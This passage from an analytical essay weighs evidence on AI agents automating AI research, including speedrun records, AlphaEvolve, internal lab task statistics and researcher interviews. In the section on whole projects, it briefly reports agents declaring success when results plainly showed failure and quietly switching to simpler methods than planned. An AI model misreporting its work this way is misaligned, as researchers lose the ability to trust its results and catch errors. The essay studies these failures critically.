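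Several features of the contest limit how far these results apply to a leading laboratory. In an earlier note, METR (2026) points out that the model has only 124 million parameters, that relevant ideas may already be in the agents' training data, and that this kind of training is one of many parts of AI research. The study also measured agents working alone. METR acknowledges that a person who chose the direction and left the tuning to an agent might do better than either would alone.

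### Success on everyday research tasks

Few research tasks have a score as clear as training time, but OpenAI's September report on its own research estimated how often agents completed ordinary requests with and without help. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam used the report's chart to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate AI's research ability. Without human intervention, agents completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. Naam estimated that their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes from January to July. METR's benchmark had put that horizon at three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam's extrapolation from ECI scores gave about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

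Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, and part of the 16-fold gap comes from how each source measures length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code. Naam's later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that someone who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. At that speed, a four-hour benchmark task would take 24 minutes, not far from the 15 minutes at OpenAI. But the later essay also finds larger gaps, 33-fold at OpenAI, even after adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools, and 41-fold at Google. With gaps that large, a tenfold correction for expertise would still leave the benchmark horizons three or four times too long.

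The 80% threshold makes the agents look weaker on long tasks than they are. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A 50% horizon would therefore be around two hours, roughly eight times the 80% horizon. Success falls slowly enough as tasks get longer that many failures probably have causes other than length.

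The kind of work is one such cause. Agents completed 79% of requests to monitor a training run without help, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communicating results, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure. Engineering has the lowest rates, despite the results on scored coding tasks. Code for a laboratory's own systems has to fit many other components, and a mistake in it can take days to show up.

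OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The doubling in success overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understates it if they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved. Testing old and new models on the same sample of past requests would avoid this problem, but many requests depend on internal systems that have since changed.

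Naam argues more broadly that fully automated research would require agents to complete long chains of such tasks. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and the agent never retries a failed step, it completes a chain of ten steps only 11% of the time. An agent that notices failed steps and repeats them will succeed more often. Noticing failure is a form of judgment, and it is easy when a program crashes but hard when an experiment finishes but gives a misleading answer.

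### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic tested judgment more directly with records of its researchers working alongside Claude between January and March 2026. The sessions involved open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that proved unhelpful. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

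Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The researcher had gone wrong in every case, so a score near 50% was easy to reach. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

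The two results give a rough idea of how a model would do on ordinary decisions. If one decision in five is a detour, a model that wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest would beat the researcher 29% of the time. It would win more than half of all decisions only if researchers went wrong at least about two-thirds of the time. Mythos Preview was therefore probably a worse guide than the researchers, although its second opinion could still help them at the right moments.

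The second set of cases also shows that the judge didn't simply favour suggestions from other copies of Claude. But because it was trained in the same way, it may still rate the same wrong ideas highly. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict where they would have led. *TasteVal*, which found that Claude Opus 5.5 had an advantage over the best human attempts, avoids this problem by running the experiments that each side chooses. But it uses problems with a set score, so someone has already decided what counts as progress.

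OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights, and another said that an idea of their own worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

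People may give themselves too much credit, and it is hard to say who had an idea that came out of a long conversation. But the answers fit the rest of the evidence. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. Researchers at the same organisation complained that agents lack research taste and produce work that needs close checking. They value agents highly for carrying out research but much less for choosing what to research. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

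### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Asking experts to rate research ideas takes less work than testing them, but the ratings can be wrong. Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Forty-nine wrote ideas, and 79 reviewed a mix of these and ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.6 versus 4.8 out of 10) and perhaps slightly less feasible.

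In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same group had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or the AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours turning the idea into an experiment and a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ideas, and on many measures they scored lower.

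An idea can therefore look original on paper and have a flaw that appears only when someone tries it. This weakens any test of research taste that relies on opinions about untried ideas, including Anthropic's comparison of next steps. The results come from a 2024 model, so they are poor evidence of how good AI ideas are now. But better models don't remove the problem of judging ideas before anyone has tried them, because it lies in the method of assessment.

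### Agents that carry out whole projects

A complete project requires both skill at research tasks and research judgment. Anthropic's most favourable example tested Claude on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

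At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the two researchers' week would have cost about $12,000, so the agents closed four times as much of the gap for about one and a half times the money. On NanoGPT, people did much better than agents at a similar budget. The most likely explanation is that contributors to the speedrun had already made most of the easy improvements, while many remained on the supervision problem. The human comparison group for the supervision problem was also small, with two people working for a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

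AI systems have done worse on projects without a score. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine learning papers with a chain of six AI agents, each responsible for one stage of the work. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. Some of the failures were in execution, such as losing track of earlier decisions or drifting towards a simpler method when the planned one proved difficult. Others were in judgment, including weak experimental design and declaring success when the results plainly showed failure.

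Four attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate, and agents have improved since. But a complete project still takes much longer than the tasks they can reliably finish alone. In October, agents at OpenAI completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and the company describes people as a core part of its research loop.

TechRadar reports that tasks OpenAI's agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. This resembles the false successes that Trehan and Chopra describe. In a long project, an agent could build several later steps on such a mistake before anyone noticed it.

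### Why scored tasks may not predict open research

In the projects above, agents did best when they could use a score to check whether an attempt had worked. An agent that speeds up training code learns within minutes whether each change helped, and it can try hundreds of changes. No such score exists for questions like why a model reasons badly or which of five research directions will matter in a year, so the agent has to decide what would count as an answer before it can start improving one.

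Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its time-horizon tasks and real work. The tasks are scored automatically, which makes them less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments. They also involve no other agents and rarely require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Research at a laboratory has all the features that these tasks lack, since teams compete for chips and a bad decision about a large training run can waste months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals often change during a real project and that people can disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

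Training can widen the difference, since scored tasks are also the easiest to train a model on. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing on AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" capabilities that other work requires, and model the possibility that only the narrow ones improve. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further and claims that automated researchers couldn't evaluate success on tasks they don't yet understand. That seems too strong, because human researchers also start without a reliable measure of success and build one as they learn.

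The available comparisons suggest that scored tests overstate how much research AI can do but are fairly good at showing which models are better. The NanoGPT maintainer would have accepted only about half of the measured gains, and the benchmark time horizon was many times longer than the one Naam found at OpenAI. But OpenAI's agents became much more successful at real tasks in the same months that benchmark scores rose, and the newest models in METR's study also had the longest expenditure horizons. A rising score is therefore good evidence that AI is becoming more useful for research, but it doesn't measure how much more useful.

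### Whether many cheap attempts can replace taste

Anthropic argues that weak research taste may matter less than these results suggest. Breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a similar argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has recently excelled, where great persistence uncovers many results that people had missed.

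The NanoGPT interviews lend this some support. Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one described about 20 hours of tinkering before seeing the first sign of one improvement. If experts also search largely by trial and error, a system that can run thousands of trials has an advantage.

The extra trials help more when the researcher is better at telling good results from bad ones. Suppose the true value of ideas follows a bell curve, and a researcher picks the idea that looks best on some test. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the chosen idea will be, depending on how strongly the test correlates with true value.

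| Ideas tried | Perfect test | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

With a perfect test, trying 1,000 ideas instead of 10 more than doubles the expected gain, even without taste in choosing them. With a weak test, trying 1,000 ideas gives about the same gain as trying 10 with a test twice as accurate. Many inexpensive attempts can therefore replace taste in choosing what to try, as long as something else reliably judges the results. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this at little cost. In the speedrun, a trial takes under two minutes but needs repeating because of noise. METR notes that the true effect of a change to a leading model's pretraining may not be clear until a laboratory has spent millions of dollars on compute.

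The calculation also assumes that each attempt is a new idea, but AI systems tend to repeat themselves. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Similarly, METR's GPT-5.5 agent produced about 650 versions of the NanoGPT code, but most were different combinations of the same few settings.

Anthropic makes a weaker claim that each researcher can direct much more work if people keep setting the direction and AI does everything else. This doesn't depend on agents having any research taste. If setting directions takes 8% of a researcher's time and AI makes the other 92% instant, the researcher could pursue about 12 times as many directions. Testing them all would take about 12 times as much experiment compute, unless the directions were better chosen or the experiments became smaller.

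## AI-found improvements to AI training

AI systems have already improved the code that trains AI models, including Google's Gemini, by making many attempts that each take little compute and keeping those that score best. Later models trained faster as a result, so the feedback loop has operated outside of tests. The only published figure for a leading model is a 1% reduction in training time. On small models, agents have cut training time by more than 10%.

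### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to improve computer programs through a loop that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database, and Gemini proposes changes to them. The evaluator scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve adds only correct programs with high scores to the database, where they become starting points for further changes.

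The system keeps the best program along with others that differ in features such as length and complexity, because a design that scores worse now may lead to a better one later. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the faster Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas and the more capable Gemini Pro supplies deeper ones. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports that one task can involve hundreds or thousands of proposed changes.

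### From a faster kernel to faster training

AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI training is a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one type of calculation on a chip. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, which the chips do in smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind also says that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

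The two percentages differ so much because the kernel is only a small part of training. If a component takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by:

f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the kernel's running time falls by about 19%. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Similarly, the researcher who spent 40% of the week coding could save at most 40% of the week by coding faster.

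| Component's share of training time | Saving if it becomes 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 50% |

Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that the team tries to find the pieces where a speedup would matter most. If this kernel was one of the best targets, most of the others probably offer less. A single 1% saving equals about four days of software progress at the historical rate of 2.7-fold a year. That rate counts calculations, and a faster kernel does the same calculations in less chip time, so the usual estimates of software progress would miss this gain.

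AlphaEvolve also wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year by May 2025. AI training is only one of the uses that benefit. If Google's computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI chips, 0.7% would equal about two days of growth.

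Two other results from 2025 have no published effect on a whole model. AlphaEvolve made an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel widely used in language models, up to 32.5% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's AI chip, and the chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly.

Google measured all of these gains itself. Long use in its data centres is good evidence that the scheduling rule works, though outsiders can't check the 0.7%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a chip's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes.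 The post gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so we can't tell whether the 1% was the first of many such savings or the largest.

The customers in the 2026 post report much larger gains. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its models train and run about four times as fast. Google sells access to AlphaEvolve and chose which customers to feature. But larger gains are still plausible, because a payments company has probably spent far less effort on its training code than Google has on Gemini's.

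### Agents and open training code

Public projects are easier to check because anyone can rerun the code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR measured agents' expenditure horizons, agents have also helped to set official records. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, count 77 records since May 2024, with AI systems credited in four. One of these, from hiverge.ai, replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%. Another, from a system called Locus, merged two chip operations so that results no longer had to pass through memory between them, which saved about 0.9%. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that Recursive, a developer of AI that improves AI, had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, or 3%. METR estimates that each 1% takes 16 hours of human work, so a 3% saving would take a little over a working week.

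Cunningham and Shetty contrast the first two changes with deeper ones made by people. Muon, a new method for updating a network's weights during training, cut the time by 21% in October 2024. Training still took 31 minutes then, and later improvements had much less time left to cut, so comparing their sizes is misleading. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements from 2025, each of which saved roughly half a second to four seconds, or about 0.3% to 3%, when a run took two to three minutes. The agents' contributions are therefore of ordinary size for their date. They do differ in kind from Muon, which came from original research, while loops and memory transfers are standard targets for anyone speeding up code.

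Prime Intellect let agents work alone on a version of the contest that fixes the model, data and architecture. After about 10,000 runs, it found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped, while Codex kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

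Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a similar loop, "autoresearch", in March 2026. An agent edited a training script, trained a small language model for five minutes on one chip, and kept the change if the model's score improved. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they cut the time needed to train a larger model to GPT-2's level by 11%. Apidog reports that a second round brought the time to 1.65 hours, down from 2.02 before either round, which implies a further reduction of about 8% from the second round.

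Karpathy thought the code was already well tuned, but he had not found these changes. The project was still young, and in one week in late January and early February, manual changes had cut the training time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, or 9%. The agent's gain is impressive for two days of unattended work, but it doesn't show that an agent would achieve 11% in two days on code that a large company has optimized for years.

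Most of the agent's successful changes adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. A new seed can improve one run by luck but shouldn't help another model. The 11% comes from testing the changes on a larger model, which was a useful check against such luck.

### Whether the gains hold on larger models

Karpathy's larger model had 24 layers instead of 12 and was still tiny by industry standards. Muon shows that an idea from a small contest can work in much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty note that several developers have adopted Muon, including the makers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. They report no comparable adoption of a change that an agent found.

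AlphaEvolve's kernel didn't have to pass this test, because it was part of Gemini's training code from the start. A faster kernel also computes the same result, so engineers can confirm the gain without training a whole model. Changing how a model learns is riskier, because the benefit may shrink or disappear at a larger scale. Agents' best-verified successes are therefore in the part of AI research where the scale of experiments matters least.

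In January 2026, TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model on the problem it is solving, produced a kernel for a calculation used by the protein-structure system AlphaFold. The kernel was over 15% faster than the best human version. In an unusually independent check, the engineers who had set the task called the result "legit" and said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed.

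All of these systems directly improve something other than themselves. AI Engineer therefore calls autoresearch "bounded optimization" and distinguishes it from a system that changes the researcher. The company Weco has tried to build such a system. Its agent AIDE writes machine learning programs, tests them and builds on the most promising. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites AIDE itself and keeps the versions that do better. Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* presents AIDE² as an experiment in recursive self-improvement.

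AIDE² comes closer to Good's machine that designs better machines, but it rewrites an agent's code rather than training a better language model to run the agent. If the model stays the same, the gains should run out once the code makes good use of the model's abilities. A rewritten agent would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop if it both scored better on research tasks and made larger improvements to its successor.

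### Ceilings and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which could produce "growth spurts", periods of fast progress that then fade. One cause is that low-level code can't run faster than the chip allows, although training as a whole has much more room to improve. For example, contributors to the speedrun have made training about 32 times faster on the same chips.

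The other cause is that the components AI doesn't improve end up using most of the training compute. Suppose two components each use half of the compute, and AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of one but doesn't change the other.

| Doublings of the improving component | Its share of the remaining cost | Overall efficiency | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | |
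| 1 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 11% | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 6% | 1.88 | 6% |

Overall efficiency never reaches 2, even if AI makes each doubling faster than the last. A laboratory that saw only the first two rows could mistake a temporary speedup for the start of an explosion. To get past that limit, AI would have to start improving the other component too.

The arithmetic of the table applies to costs that add up, such as the time that different kernels take within one step. A better optimizer reduces the number of training steps, while a faster kernel reduces the time each step takes, so their savings multiply and neither makes the other less valuable. If the optimizer cuts the steps by 20% and the kernel cuts the time per step by 10%, training takes 28% less time. The table's arithmetic is therefore a strong reason to expect spurts from kernels, but a weaker reason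 to expect them from software as a whole.

Sudden improvements also happen without AI, and they can follow a plateau that could be mistaken for a limit. *Recursive self-improvement*, by metacriticcapital, quotes an account in which the speedrun record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months.

### The apple-picking model

Limits on AI's abilities could produce spurts even where the software has plenty of room to improve. The apple-picking model, which METR used to explain why its agents stalled on the speedrun, comes from Cunningham and Shetty. In their equation, people can reach every apple, or possible improvement, and agents can reach only the share h nearest the ground. The share of apples left on the tree is:

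h · e^(−pH − aG) + (1−h) · e^(−pH)

H is spending on people and G is spending on agents, while p and a measure how quickly people and agents, respectively, find the improvements within their reach. The first term covers improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find, so spending on agents shrinks only the first term.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The next table shows the share of all apples picked, calculated from the formula with p = 0.1 and a = 1.

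| Total spending | Agents alone | People alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| 30 | 40% | 95% | 96% |

Agents make faster progress at first, but people overtake them at a budget of about 5 units. The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people. Those 1.8 units produce as much progress as about 4 units spent on people. This saving stays the same however large the total budget is, and progress after the switch continues at the human pace.

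Standard models of automated research instead predict that better AI permanently raises the pace of progress, whether they treat AI as a tool that makes people faster or as extra researchers. They also describe the state of research by a single number, such as software efficiency. In the apple-picking model, two projects with equal efficiency can have very different prospects, because one may still have many low apples while the other has only high ones.

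An agent's value therefore depends on who has already worked on the code. Cunningham and Shetty equate the best agents of March 2026 with about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, so the estimate is rough. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes how AI helped solve the easiest problems in a well-known collection of unsolved ones. It helped solve about fifty, but some six hundred remain.

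The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and it assumes that picking one apple doesn't affect the others. The second assumption probably makes agents look less useful than they are. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can open up new work for agents, and Prime Intellect's agents made further progress when people set new records. If every new idea from a person leaves settings for an agent to tune, agents would add to each advance and make progress permanently faster, though its pace would still depend on how quickly people had new ideas.

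### Whether AI's reach is growing fast enough

The main reply to the apple-picking model is that each new generation of AI can reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty add this to a second version of the model, in which the apples picked so far determine how high the next generation can reach. Progress then sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above the current reach. Suppose every 100 apples picked raise the next generation's reach by 1.2 metres. If each metre of tree holds 100 apples, a gain of one metre leads to a gain of 1.2 metres, then 1.44, and progress accelerates. If each metre holds only 80, the gains shrink to 0.96 metres, then 0.92, and progress slows.

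Agents have clearly become better at improving AI training. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code from an earlier record and asked them to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints describing it. Even the best agent recovered less than half of the speedup. A year later, agents were contributing new records, and in METR's study newer models made progress where older ones made none. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

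OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth also suggests that the company had not quickly run out of uses for agents, although most of the agents' work probably consisted of helping people rather than searching for improvements independently.

Each new generation of AI can find further savings and raise the pace of progress without making it keep accelerating. If software improves 2.7-fold a year and three new generations of AI a year each add a one-off saving of 1%, the yearly gain rises only to about 2.8-fold. If each saves 11%, as in Karpathy's first round, the gain rises to about 3.8-fold, which is 35% faster when measured in doublings. If the savings then stay at 11%, the pace stays at about 3.8-fold a year. For AI's contribution to keep accelerating progress, each generation would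 have to find more than the last, or the generations would have to arrive at ever shorter intervals.

The published cases can't show whether that is happening, because the savings of 1%, 3% and 11% come from different code, with different amounts of earlier human work and different budgets. METR also warns that reports of AI contributions are biased toward successes and rarely show how much human effort the same gain would have taken. Giving each new model the same saved code and the same budget would be a fairer test, especially on the training code of a leading model, where people have already found most of the easy improvements.

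## What researchers expect AI to automate, and how fast

So far, agents have improved training code mainly by tuning settings and speeding up calculations, while most new ideas have come from people. AI researchers interviewed in 2024 expected roughly this division of labour, though most expected it to arrive more slowly. They agreed much less about what would follow full automation. Five researchers who considered the same scenario estimated that AI would progress at anywhere from 1.5 to 20 times its recent pace.

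### Which tasks would come first

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits about their work and what AI would take over in the next five years. They described research as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and studying the results. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are important, but their descriptions suggest that this takes relatively little time. Coding and debugging take much longer, even for senior researchers who also manage other people.

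All eight therefore expected engineering to account for most of the automation, but they disagreed about how far it would go.

| Outlook for the next five years | Researchers | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely optimistic | 2 | Agents write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could take over half or more of the researchers' work |
| Somewhat optimistic | 4 | AI assistants keep improving but can fully automate few tasks |
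| Pessimistic | 2 | AI helps with easier programming but has little effect on research |

Two years later, the extremely optimistic outlook looks the most accurate so far. Agents at OpenAI now write code and launch training runs at a researcher's request, although they still need help with most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. One of Owen's participants called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit, but the evidence on researchers at Anthropic already suggests a gain of at least about 50%. The five-year forecast period doesn't end until 2029.

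Owen also showed the researchers two tasks from tests then in development. One was to replace a model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another, with a version that needs less computation, and measure the result. The other was to fix a bug in how a program schedules work on a chip. Six of the eight thought that AI able to do such tasks would automate a substantial part of their work. One estimated 60% of their time, while another said it would save hours or days in a project lasting months. Six also doubted that AI would reach this level soon. Those doubts were probably too strong, since by 2026 agents were rewriting chip-level code well enough to set records in the NanoGPT speedrun.

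The researchers named five weaknesses that AI would have to overcome: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. One researcher's example of open-ended planning was an agent that has to work out for itself how to raise a model's score from 75% to 80%. Agents have since become good at problems with a clear score, such as this one. Another participant asked about reliability: when an agent reports that a new method failed, how would anyone know whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake? Reliability is still a problem, and OpenAI's researchers complain that they have to check agents' work closely.

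### Five estimates for a fully automated laboratory

In March 2024, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies what would happen after AI had taken over all the tasks. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the interviews. In the scenario they discussed, 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast. Forethought later used the same 900-fold increase in labour in its simulation.

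In this scenario, the company's chips for training and experiments kept increasing at the recent rate, and the AI workers had additional chips of their own. The researchers compared that scenario with a future that had the same compute for research but no automation, so their answers still isolate the effect of extra labour. The table converts their answers into multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Pace of AI progress | Faster experiments from running them at smaller scale |
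|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for 3 years' worth of progress, 2–2.5 for 10, 3 for 30 | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth | More than from removing all bugs (1.5–2 times) |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' worth | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, 2.5–3.3 for 10 | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth, 5–10 for 10 | 15–20% |

Forethought summarises the answers as progress 2 to 20 times faster and stresses how uncertain the researchers were. That range covers most of the dispute about whether labour can replace experiments. If software supplies half of AI progress, software must improve 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and 39 times as fast to raise it 20-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute and λ = 1, 900 times the labour would triple the pace of software progress if the elasticity of substitution σ between research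 labour and experiment compute were about 0.6. A 39-fold increase would require σ slightly above 1.

The researchers also differed on whether progress would keep speeding up. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months and the next seven years' worth to take about three years, so progress would slow to roughly twice the normal pace after an initial burst. Researcher 5 expected progress to accelerate, with the first three years' worth taking a year and the next seven taking at most another year. Researcher 1 also expected acceleration, but from a much lower starting point. Because compute kept growing in the scenario, neither Researcher 5's answer nor Researcher 1's implies that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

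Most of the five thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not help enormously. Another pointed out that coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. However, some methods work only on large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2.

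The researchers also disagreed about research taste. One thought competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as noisy results allow. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AI that picked more of those could speed up research a lot. Two researchers expected better-designed experiments to save only about 10–15%, while two others expected at least a twofold speedup. In *TasteVal*, the best AI system reached comparable results 2.3 times as fast as the best human attempts, which supports the higher estimates, at least for small experiments. Nobody has fully automated a laboratory, so the estimates of the overall pace remain untested.

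### What researchers said in 2025

For the largest of these interview studies, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, after coding agents had come into wide use. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

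Seventeen of the 25 described a path much like the one Owen's participants had expected. AI would first speed up coding, then handle parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally run whole projects. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily, but that telling good ones from bad would be hard.

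Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some participants thought engineers could overcome a compute shortage by building more, while others saw physical limits that might prevent explosive growth. The first group's optimism depends on adding compute, so it doesn't directly support the idea that explosive growth could happen on a fixed stock of chips.

Current employees of leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. Employees may know more, since they see progress before the public does, and one former employee said that people inside the laboratories had seen earlier objections proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress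 investors. Academics face pressure to be skeptical, and one said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". With only seven employees and nine academics, the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from what employees know and how much from who chooses to join the companies. Since the interviews, agents have improved at coding about as the employees expected, but they have made less progress at coming up with original ideas.

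Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself, yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The definition participants heard described AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. This could mean steady exponential growth (r = 1) or ever-shorter doublings (r > 1), so two people could agree that an intelligence explosion was likely but have different outcomes in mind.

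The sample also favours people who already took the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. One person identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude classified participants' positions for the charts. The counts are therefore a better guide to which arguments researchers find important than to how many researchers hold each view.

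### How much more people think they achieve

Surveys of people who already use AI rely less on speculation. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they said it increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question.

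The speed question was about how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. METR measured value with three questions:

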